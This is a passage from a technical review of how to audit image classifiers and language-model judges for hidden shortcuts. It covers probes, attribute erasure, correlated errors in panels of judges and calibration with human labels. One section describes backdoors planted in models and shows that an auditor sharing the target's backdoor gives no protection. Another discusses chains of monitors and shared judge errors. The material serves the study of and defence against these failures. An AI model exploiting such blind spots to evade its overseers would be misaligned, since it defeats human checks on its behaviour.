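Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about spurious features, and that only TCAV was effective for those who had. But when people who had not been told saw heatmaps or TCAV scores, their median rating was still one point lower for the flawed model than for the normal one. TCAV made the same difference for people who had been told. The flawed model's rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, so these users had doubts but did not reject the model. In a real audit, doubts that small could easily be mistaken for a null result.

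Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the information, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 models that relied on each artefact and 100 that did not, using simple computer-generated images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of model a single explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the artefact, the images and the type of explanation.

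On one set of images, the auditing network was at least 98% accurate when given heatmaps, even for images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the classifier was trained on 140 models whose reliance on that exact artefact was already known. A developer who doesn't know about the artefact cannot assemble such a collection, so the result shows that the evidence exists but not that anyone could use it to find an unknown shortcut. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier to recognise reliance on tags and stripes, then check whether it also recognises reliance on blur.

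Cardozo and colleagues also suggest that if their classifier did no better than guessing, the explanations would contain no information about the shortcut. This repeats the mistake about probes. Their formula for the classifier's loss includes a term for how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one, and they say this term is usually not negligible.

### Inputs that an auditor cannot tell apart

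Mahran's preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) extends the earlier point about identical features to every kind of auditor. If an auditor registers exactly the same information about two inputs, it must give both the same verdict.

Suppose a probe p reads the target's representation φ. If p(φ(x)) and p(φ(x′)) differ for two images x and x′, then φ(x) and φ(x′) must differ, so the target represents the images differently. If the probe's outputs are equal, the target may still distinguish the images. A probe can therefore be used to prove that a distinction is present, but it can be used to prove that one is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation.

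Most probes discard much of the information in a representation. A linear probe on a representation of 768 numbers reduces them to one weighted sum, so it cannot detect any change that leaves the sum the same, however much that change affects the target. A more complex probe would treat fewer distinct representations as identical, but it would still do so for some, as would any auditor brought in to check it.

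This argument follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't depend on the more ambitious claims in the rest of the preprint. It applies to inputs that produce exactly the same numbers in the auditor. In practice, two images usually produce slightly different numbers, and an auditor may have the information to tell them apart but fail to use it, as CLIP did with left and right.

The developer can avoid this problem by pasting the same gull onto two backgrounds and comparing φ(x) with φ(x′) without a probe. If the two are identical, this proves that the change of background makes no difference for this gull. But real networks seldom produce identical representations of different pictures, and the proof doesn't cover other gulls.

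### What do zero detections in 300 images show?

Even a good auditor can only examine a sample. Suppose a developer draws 300 images at random from those the bird classifier will handle, and an auditor looks for cases where the decision depended on the background but finds none.

Let p be the true share of such cases and s the auditor's sensitivity to them. Each image then has a probability of at least sp of producing a detection, since false alarms can only add to the total. The chance of no detections in n independently drawn images is at most

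(1 − sp)ⁿ

Setting the chance of finding nothing to 5% gives the usual 95% upper confidence limit on p, approximately 3/(ns). If the true share were above this limit, the chance of finding nothing would be less than 5%.

| Auditor's sensitivity | Upper limit on p after 0 detections in 300 | Images needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | about 300 |
| 50% | 2% | about 600 |
| 10% | 10% | about 3,000 |
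| Unknown | none | no number is enough |

If the auditor's sensitivity is unknown, it could be zero, and the auditor would then report no detections in a million images even if the spurious feature were present. The developer has to measure the sensitivity first, for instance by planting cases and counting how many the auditor detects.

A shortcut can be serious even if it affects only 1% or 2% of images. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Suppose the developer's sample has the same mix, and the classifier gets every waterbird on land wrong because of the background. If these are the only cases, a perfect auditor would still have a 3% chance of finding none in 300 images. With a sensitivity of 50%, the chance rises to 17%. Sampling 300 waterbirds on land would reveal the shortcut, but the developer would have to know which group to sample.

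The sensitivity in the formula also has to apply to the specific kind of case being searched for. The auditor that labelled backgrounds from the bird alone detected water with 85% sensitivity overall but never detected it behind a landbird. A developer looking for landbirds on water who divided by 0.85 would get a precise but meaningless limit. The vision-language judges that Khan and colleagues tested similarly missed some kinds of planted error more often than others.

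The limit also applies only to the population the images came from. If every X-ray in the sample is from one hospital, finding no reliance on a metal token doesn't show that the model would ignore the token in X-rays from another hospital that uses one.

### Erasing an attribute with a guarantee

Some guarantees are possible if the developer can name and label the attribute, and the clearest is for linear probes. *LEACE* proves that if, and only if, the average representation is the same for each value of the attribute, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than it would by giving the same answer for every image. This holds for any convex loss function, including the standard ones.

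One direction of the proof is short. For a linear probe and a convex loss, the average loss over the water images is at least as large as the loss on their average representation, and the same is true of the land images. If the two average representations are equal, the probe can do no better than it would if every image had the same representation.

The paper's method, also called LEACE, uses this to erase an attribute. It first rescales the representation so that all directions vary equally and independently. It then removes the direction in which the averages for water and land differ, and undoes the rescaling. As a formula,

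r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is now the representation of an image, μ is the average representation, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P keeps only the direction to be removed. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the representation least, in terms of mean squared distance.

The guarantee applies to linear probes and to the images used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured what the guarantee does not cover. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, using representations from four widely used image encoders. The table gives the AUROC for telling faces with the attribute from faces without it.

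| Check after LEACE | AUROC (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the images used for the erasure | 0.500 |
| Linear probe on new images | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network on new images | 0.863 to 0.903 |

An auditor who looked only at the first row would report perfect erasure, but the mathematics guarantees that score for any set of images. A small neural network could still recover most attributes well.

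How much the remaining information matters depends on the target. If the target is a linear layer on top of the erased representation, its average score is the same for images with and without the attribute. A target with more layers could use what the linear probe missed. A null result is therefore more convincing if the probe is at least as powerful as the part of the target that comes after the representation. Even then, training may fail to find the best probe of that kind. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can reliably hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

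### Why the check has to be made within each class

Equalising the averages over all images has a further problem. A classifier that does not use the background should treat waterbirds on land like waterbirds on water. He and colleagues prove that if the attribute (here, the background) and the label (the type of bird) are correlated, erasing the attribute over all images cannot achieve this for linear scores unless the scores can also no longer separate the classes.

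A score can have the same average on two backgrounds and still depend heavily on the background within each class. In the Waterbirds training images, 85.2% of pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of pictures with land. Suppose a linear score is higher for waterbirds than for landbirds by an amount d on either background. Pictures with water would then have a higher average score because more of them show waterbirds. The averages can be equal only if both kinds of bird score lower on water than on land by (0.852 − 0.016) × d, or about 0.84d.

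He and colleagues found a similar result in a dataset of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest drain, which 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had, compared with only 1% of the others. They were concerned about privacy, since a drain reveals past treatment, but an auditor looking for a shortcut would face the same problem.

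After LEACE, the representations passed two common audits even though they still contained information about drains beyond what the diagnosis reveals. A linear probe for drains scored exactly 0.5 on the images used for the erasure. On new images, the best classifier for drains scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier still separated those with and without drains at 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure.

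The erasure also reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865 and left about as much information about drains for a nonlinear classifier to find. So a large drop in accuracy after an overall erasure is poor evidence that a target relied on the attribute, because much of the drop can come from the correlation between the attribute and the diagnosis.

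*LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and compared how accurately a classifier recognised the professions of men and women. Erasure reduced the typical gap between men and women in the same profession from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations brought the gap back up to 15.8 points, even though no linear probe for gender could do better than guessing on them.

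Checking within each class is better, but a null result still does not prove that the feature is absent. He and colleagues note that an AUROC of 0.5 within classes is necessary for the attribute to be absent, but not sufficient. The classifier may have failed to find a real dependence, or averaging over the classes may hide one class in which it did well.

### Testing for a small enough difference

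For a named attribute with true labels, a developer can also use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the target's accuracy gap is small. The developer first chooses the largest acceptable gap, say 5 percentage points. The target passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5, which keeps the risk of wrongly passing a model at about 5%. The usual significance test is unsuitable because a small sample makes it less likely to detect a gap, so testing on less data makes a model look better.

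Suppose the target gets 90% of waterbirds right on both backgrounds. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on each background, so the interval for the accuracy gap is about 2.8 points either side of zero, and the target passes. A new collection of the same total size with the training set's mix would have 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The interval would widen to 6.8 points either side, and the target would fail for lack of evidence. An ordinary significance test on the same 1,113 images would find "no significant difference" for any observed gap up to about 8 points.

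He and colleagues used a one-sided version of this idea. Before their main experiment, they set a margin for how much more information about drains their new method could leave than LEACE did. The measured difference in AUROC was −0.004, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.014, well inside the margin of 0.0785. They describe the margin as the noise level of their measurement, not as an acceptable amount of leakage, which has to be judged separately.

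Passing an equivalence test shows only that the gap is small on average, for one attribute and one population. The target may still use the attribute, because opposite effects on different birds can cancel out.

A developer might want the stronger conclusion that the target's output is independent of the background once everything legitimate is held fixed. With only two kinds of bird to hold fixed, the developer can test this by shuffling the background labels within each kind many times and checking whether the real labels predict the output better than the shuffled ones. The test keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, but a weak probe can still miss a real dependence.

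Testing whether a network's output depends on the background is much harder when the thing to hold fixed is continuous, such as the size of the bird in the picture. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no such test works in general. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever the output and the background are independent given size, it will also detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however many images the developer collects. Useful tests exist only under extra assumptions, for instance that the output changes smoothly with size. The developer could instead sort the birds into size bands and test within each band, but would then have to assume that differences in size within a band don't matter.

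## Do more auditors make the verdict safer?

A developer who doesn't fully trust one auditor can use several and take a majority vote. Suppose three auditors each label backgrounds with 80% accuracy and make unrelated errors. The majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Nine such auditors would reach 98%. But three copies of the same auditor always vote the same way, so their majority stays at 80%. In general, if three auditors each mislabel 20 of 100 images, the majority's accuracy depends on how their 60 errors overlap.

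| Where the errors fall | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| No two auditors mislabel the same image | 100% |
| Errors are unrelated | 89.6% |
| All three mislabel the same 20 images | 80% |
| Exactly two auditors mislabel each of 30 images | 70% |

Voting also helps less when some images are harder than others. If all three auditors are always right on the same half of the images and 60% accurate on the rest, where their errors are independent, each is 80% accurate overall, but their majority vote is only 82.4% accurate.

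A shared shortcut can push each auditor's accuracy below 50% in the group that matters most, and majority voting then lowers it further. Suppose every auditor tends to answer "water" when shown a waterbird, so that each recognises a land background behind a waterbird only 40% of the time. A majority of three gets 35% of these images right, and a majority of nine gets 27%. Overall accuracy could still rise because the group is small.

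Many auditors return scores, which the developer averages. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use an old formula from survey statistics to calculate how much a panel of J judges is worth. If the judges' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average is as precise as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with uncorrelated errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

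### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone used neural networks as auditors. In N-version programming, several people independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of the independence assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from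 every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases.

Some earlier experiments treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not detect a mistake that both versions made. Knight and Leveson instead compared every version with a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet on some inputs eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, more than any of them did, independent failures would produce an input that defeated eight programs in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size. The experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to a quotation on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog.

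The likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When the researchers asked which parts were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. Neural auditors trained on the same photographs and captions have even more in common than the programmers did.

The experiment covers one problem and one group of students. Supporters of the method disputed it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment doesn't show that voting is useless, and they conclude only that engineers should use it with care and include shared errors when they calculate reliability.

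Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for life-critical software, because the required failure rates are so low. Independence is easier to study in neural auditors, because they make enough mistakes for a developer with true labels to count how often two of them err on the same image.

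The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Two kinds of judge, the same mistakes

Using auditors of different designs seems a natural way to avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two kinds of judge. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while language-model judges reason before they answer. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against criteria, covering 5,003 text-criterion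 pairs that people had already graded.

For each of the seven datasets that mostly used graded scales, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If errors were independent, the figure would be 50.3%. That baseline is based on how often each language model gives the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and correct grade, so a general tendency to grade harshly does not explain the excess. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

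In some of these errors, the judges' answer may have been as defensible as the official label. Six of the seven datasets had several human raters, and those raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors there. They were unanimous on only the other ten, which is a small sample to draw conclusions from.

Combining the judges brought little improvement. The researchers simulated a system that keeps Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and otherwise asks a language model. With the cheaper language models, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Such a system improves on the language model only where Jev is right and the language model is wrong, and there were few such cases among the Jev verdicts it kept. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly better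 than using the most accurate one. Systems that started with the Decider gained little because the Decider was already the best single judge on six of the nine datasets. The main benefit of combining judges was lower cost, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

Auditors with different designs can still have similar training. The Decider was trained partly on examples labelled by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three language-model judges. TypeSafe does not disclose the data it used to train Jev. The results fit Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

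### An error that every judge shares

A developer with only the judges' scores cannot detect an error that all the judges make. Afrin and Shihab prove this in one line. Let q be the score an answer deserves and eⱼ the error of judge j. Then for any amount h,

score of judge j = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Suppose nine judges rate how balanced an answer is and all give it 7 out of 10. It may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may overrate it by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the developer which is true. (An error of 2 points on every answer would at least leave their ranking intact. The harmful kind varies from answer to answer, for instance when every judge overrates confident writing.)

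Disagreement among judges, which developers often treat as a warning, measures only the part of the error that the judges do not share. The table shows two imaginary panels of nine judges. Disagreement here is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the shared error | 2 points | 0 |
| Typical size of each judge's own error | 1 point | 2 points |
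| Disagreement | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Average squared error of the panel's average | 4.1 | 0.4 |

The auditors in Panel A agree much more closely, but the panel's squared error is nine times as large, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

The problem grows when a developer uses the panel to select among many candidates, such as retrained versions of a target or different answers to one question. The candidate with the highest score will often be one that the panel overrates. If the errors follow a bell curve and average zero, Afrin and Shihab's result limits the expected overrating of the winner to

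√(2v ln K)

where K is the number of candidates and v is the average squared error of the panel's average. With 100 candidates the limit is about 6.2 points for Panel A and 2.0 for Panel B. These are upper limits, and the actual overrating may be smaller.

A stronger judge can serve as a reference, but it makes errors too. If the developer subtracts its score from every other judge's score, its errors appear in all the differences and look exactly like an error that the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with unrelated errors can remove this distortion. They recommend references of different kinds, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate language-model judge.

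### What a new auditor has to add

Mahran's preprint argues that what matters in a group of auditors is "diversity of discrimination, not a count". It treats each auditor as a way of sorting inputs into classes, where inputs the auditor cannot tell apart go in the same class. A new auditor increases what the group can distinguish only if it separates at least one pair of inputs that every existing auditor puts in the same class.

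For example, one auditor may confuse fog with water and another may confuse fog with land. Neither can identify all three backgrounds alone, but together they can, because only fog makes the first answer "water" and the second answer "land". A third auditor that also confuses fog with water would add nothing. The criterion doesn't cover random errors, so running the same auditor several times can still help if its answers vary by chance.

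A majority vote may discard the distinction a new auditor adds. Suppose two auditors infer the background from the bird alone, like the useless auditor described earlier, and a third labels every background correctly. On the Waterbirds training images, the two outvote the third on all 240 images where the bird and background don't match. A developer who looks at the images on which the auditors disagree would instead find exactly these 240, which make up the two groups needed to expose a shortcut.

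### What does disagreement prove?

Disagreement between two auditors also shows, without any true labels, that they cannot both be perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this observation.

With yes-or-no labels, the number of disagreements between two judges is the minimum number of errors they have made in total. If they differ on 20 of 100 items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 20, so at least one judge has made 10 or more errors. This holds however correlated their errors are. The count doesn't show which judge is worse or whether the 20 errors are split 10 and 10 or 20 and 0. In the Waterbirds example, one auditor was wrong in all 240 disagreements, but the count alone would show only that at least one of the two had made 120 or more errors.

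Two auditors that agree on every item could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. A developer can therefore reject a pair of auditors for disagreeing, but needs evidence other than agreement to approve a pair.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this logic into an alarm. The developer sets a minimum standard, such as correctly labeling more than half the items in each class. A program then checks, for every possible answer key, whether both judges could meet the standard. If no key allows it, at least one judge must be below standard.

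The paper's example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, which GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The paper reports that no answer key puts both graders above 50% on all three labels. This appears to be a mistake. The graders' published answers are consistent with a key of 6 As, 14 Bs and 5 ties. With that key, GPT-4 would get 5 As, 10 Bs and 5 ties right, and the researchers would get 4 As, 14 Bs and 3 ties right, so both would be above 50% on every label. The method is sound, but it should not have raised an alarm here.

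GPT-4 and the researchers differed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one of them made 5 or more errors. Measured against the majority vote of human experts, GPT-4 made 11 errors and the researchers made 10. The minimum of 5 was well below both counts, partly because the two graders also agreed on some wrong answers.

Stronger conclusions are possible if the judges' errors are known to be unrelated. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) shows how to grade three yes-or-no judges from their votes alone. The seven unknowns are the share of items whose correct answer is yes, and each judge's accuracy on the yes items and on the no items. Three judges can vote in eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent equations. The equations have two solutions, one of which reverses the answer key, and the developer picks the one in which the judges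 are more accurate.

In the paper's experiment, neural networks predicted whether the people in 20,000 census records had jobs. To keep their errors nearly independent, Corrada-Emmanuel trained them on separate records and gave each a different set of features. In 3,015 cases, exactly two of three networks chose the less common label, and they were wrong in 71% of those cases. Majority voting was right on 85.0% of all records, and using the algebra to decide which side to believe for each pattern of votes raised this to 91.4%. That is only slightly better than the 90% achieved by always choosing the more common label.

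Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that such methods could end a chain of monitors after one step, since the judges' accuracy could be estimated from their own votes. But someone would then have to check that the judges' errors are unrelated, instead of checking the judges themselves. It is also hard to give image auditors separate features, because they usually work from the same pixels.

### Comparing a model with its peers

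Another way to use several models is to compare the target with similar models and look for answers that stand out. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) did this with six vision-language models in *VISTA*. They asked each model neutral questions about images on 19 topics, including demographic groups, company brands and political ideas, and sampled ten answers to each question. Another language model then grouped answers that meant the same thing.

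VISTA gives each model a suspicion score for each question:

suspicion = confidence × divergence

Confidence is 1 if all ten of a model's answers mean the same thing. Divergence measures how much its answers differ from the average of the other models' answers, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. VISTA flags scores of 0.6 or more for people to review.

VISTA flagged 142 of the 11,400 results, and human annotators confirmed 137 of them (96.5%) as real anomalies, so few flags were false alarms. One model, LLaVA-NeXT, consistently described McDonald's in terms of labour exploitation and harm to health, while the others gave mixed descriptions. Liao and colleagues do not know how many anomalies VISTA missed.

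VISTA cannot detect a skew that all six models share, because the divergence is then zero. If every model mistook a gull in a forest for a landbird, it would flag none of them. If five made that mistake every time and the sixth was always right, the sixth would score 1 and the others about 0.33, so VISTA would flag only the model without the shortcut. Liao and colleagues present it as a way to find anomalies in particular models and say that it does not detect every shared bias. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a model's answers, but one can infer little about the pool as a whole from an absence of flags.

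### Who checks the first auditor?

The clearest test of an auditor that shares the target's fault comes from computer security. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model to make it give a particular wrong answer whenever its input contains a certain mark. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model as the auditor to protect an image classifier that may have a backdoor. If the auditor finds too little support for the classifier's answer, the system uses the auditor's answer instead.

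The method assumes that the auditor is clean. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated one test with auditors that had backdoors of their own. The last column gives the share of marked images on which the attack still succeeded.

| Auditor | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor with a different mark | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Same mark, different wrong answer | 93.9% | 0.0% |
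| Same mark, same wrong answer | 93.7% | 100% |

An auditor with a different flaw from the target's was nearly as useful as one with no flaw. When the auditor shared the target's flaw, it gave no protection, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the failure.

Xu and colleagues consider the last case unlikely because an attacker would have to compromise two separately distributed models in the same way. That is reasonable for planted flaws, but two models can learn the same ordinary shortcut from similar photographs without any coordination.

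For a compromised auditor, the paper proposes a trust chain, in which a model the developer already trusts checks the auditor before the auditor checks the target. The trusted model may not have to be very capable, because a weak model without the flaw can be a better check than a strong one that has it. In another of the paper's tests, on photographs of house numbers, the auditor could recognise only 13.4% of the digits by itself, yet the attack success rate stayed below 2%.

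The chain still begins with a model that someone assumes to be clean. If that model has the same flaw, it can approve the auditor, which can approve the target. The developer then has two favourable verdicts instead of one, but both depend on an assumption that no model in the chain has tested.

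## What outside evidence can calibrate an auditor, and how much is needed?

When models only check one another, nothing tests the assumption that the first one is sound. A developer can get outside evidence in three ways. People can label a sample of the cases the auditor has judged. The developer can train models with a known shortcut and count how many the auditor detects. Or the developer can edit an image, for instance by replacing the water behind a gull with forest, and see whether the target model changes its answer.

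Human labels can calibrate an auditor only on things that people can see. A person can tell whether a photograph shows water, or whether an explanation mentions it, but not whether the classifier used it. Finding that out requires an experiment on the classifier.

### Correcting the auditor's count

Suppose again that the bird classifier writes a sentence to explain each decision. A language-model judge reads 10,000 of these explanations and flags 12% of them for citing the background. People have checked some of its verdicts and found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If θ is the true share of explanations that cite the background, the judge should flag a share

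p = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

because it catches 80% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

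The answer depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12% would imply a true share of only 2.9%.

| Per 1,000 explanations | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the background | 93 | 29 |
| Correctly flagged | 75 | 23 |
| False alarms | 45 | 97 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |

Most explanations do not cite the background, so a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many flags. At a specificity of 0.88, false alarms would account for all 12%. Below that, the formula gives a negative share, so the error rates must be wrong for this collection. Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 would lower the estimate from 9.3% to 8.2%.

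The developer only has estimates of the two error rates, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the judge has read n explanations, and people have checked its verdicts on m that cite the background and r that do not, the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/r] / (sens + spec − 1)²

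With 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.7%. About 94% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so having the judge read another million explanations would barely narrow the interval. If people checked 1,000 explanations that do not cite the background, instead of 100, the interval would narrow to about 2 percentage points on either side.

Edwards and colleagues' example shows how much the correction can depend on a single test result. Of 225 pregnant people in an East African survey, 12 tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity estimate came from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more of the 32 had tested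 positive.

Checks on automatic labellers can have the same weakness. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) compares a labeller with blind human judgments of 120 answers from language models. People called 91 of the answers unfair, and the labeller caught 83 of them, so its sensitivity can be estimated fairly well. It also flagged 3 of the other 29, but with so few answers in that group, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

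### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can also correct the count without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer measures how far the judge's count is off in that sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the basic estimate as

θ = (share the judge flags outside the sample) + (share people flag in the sample − share the judge flags in the sample)

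Suppose people read 300 of the explanations and find that 30 cite the background, while the judge flags 38 of the same 300. The judge has overcounted by 2.7 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting that from its 12% estimate gives 9.3%. The human labels alone would have given 10%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge flagged a slightly higher share of the sample than of the other explanations, which suggests that the sample contained a higher share of real cases.

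If the judge is poor, its noise can make this estimate worse than the plain human one. The standard remedy is to average the two estimates, weighted to minimise the variance. With the judge from the example, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.3 for the human labels alone, so the 300 labels give about the same precision as 530 would without the judge.

Estimating the judge's error rates from the same 300 labels and then applying the Rogan-Gladen formula would give an interval of 3.7 points either side, which is wider than the interval from the labels alone. A random sample of 300 contains only about 28 explanations that cite the background, too few to measure sensitivity well, and the formula doesn't directly use the share that people found to cite it. The advantage of this method is that a developer can reuse the error rates for another target, if they still hold there.

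Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge errs, but it requires correct human labels for a random sample of the target's outputs. The developer has to collect a new sample for each target.

### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while controlling the risk of certifying a model above it. The developer uses a small set of human-labeled outputs to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The developer then converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge may flag, and lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty in both estimates.

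Suppose at most 15% of a model's explanations may cite the background. A judge with the error rates above would flag 0.80 × 15% + 0.05 × 85%, or 16.25%, of the explanations from a model exactly at that limit. With 300 human labels and a 5% risk of false certification, the test lowers this threshold to about 13.6%. The judge flagged 12%, so the model passes.

The theorem from Feng and colleagues limits the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe the 5% as a guarantee for finite samples. With very few human labels, the true risk could exceed 5%, and they warn about samples with fewer than five labels or with rare failures. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test kept false certifications at about the chosen level.

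Feng and colleagues also prove when adding the judge makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone. The judge in the example does not qualify, because its (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² is 0.56 and would have to exceed 0.90. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 would qualify easily. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually detected more of the good models, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues still prefer their own test for diagnosis, because it shows the developer what kind of errors the judge makes.

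Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more from a small number of labels by ruling out implausible error rates. They look for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts, while keeping the judge's two rates within set bounds. For example, if the judge caught 22 of 28 real cases, its sensitivity would have to fall between roughly 0.68 and 0.85.

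Shen and colleagues compute the bounds from the human labels, so their method still needs them, although the bounds could in principle come from elsewhere. Bounds alone would leave a wide range of possible true shares. If the developer knew only that the sensitivity lay between 0.70 and 0.90 and the specificity between 0.93 and 0.97, a flagged share of 12% would be compatible with any true share from 6.0% to 13.4%.

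Shen and colleagues deliberately set tight bounds, at 75% probability, to reduce random variation, accepting that the bounds will sometimes exclude the true rate and bias the result. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version with separate bounds for cases where the judge is more or less confident had an error up to 30% lower than the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions would be equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. Both figures are best cases, and the largest gains came when labels were scarce.

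### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on all unbiased corrections of this kind. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the developer collects. A developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

The judge's value depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. One human label combined with unlimited verdicts is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the target. The table shows these limits for a target that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge that gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000.

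| The judge's 100 errors | ρ² | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Passes 50 wrong answers, fails 50 right ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Fails 100 right answers | 0.44 | 180 |

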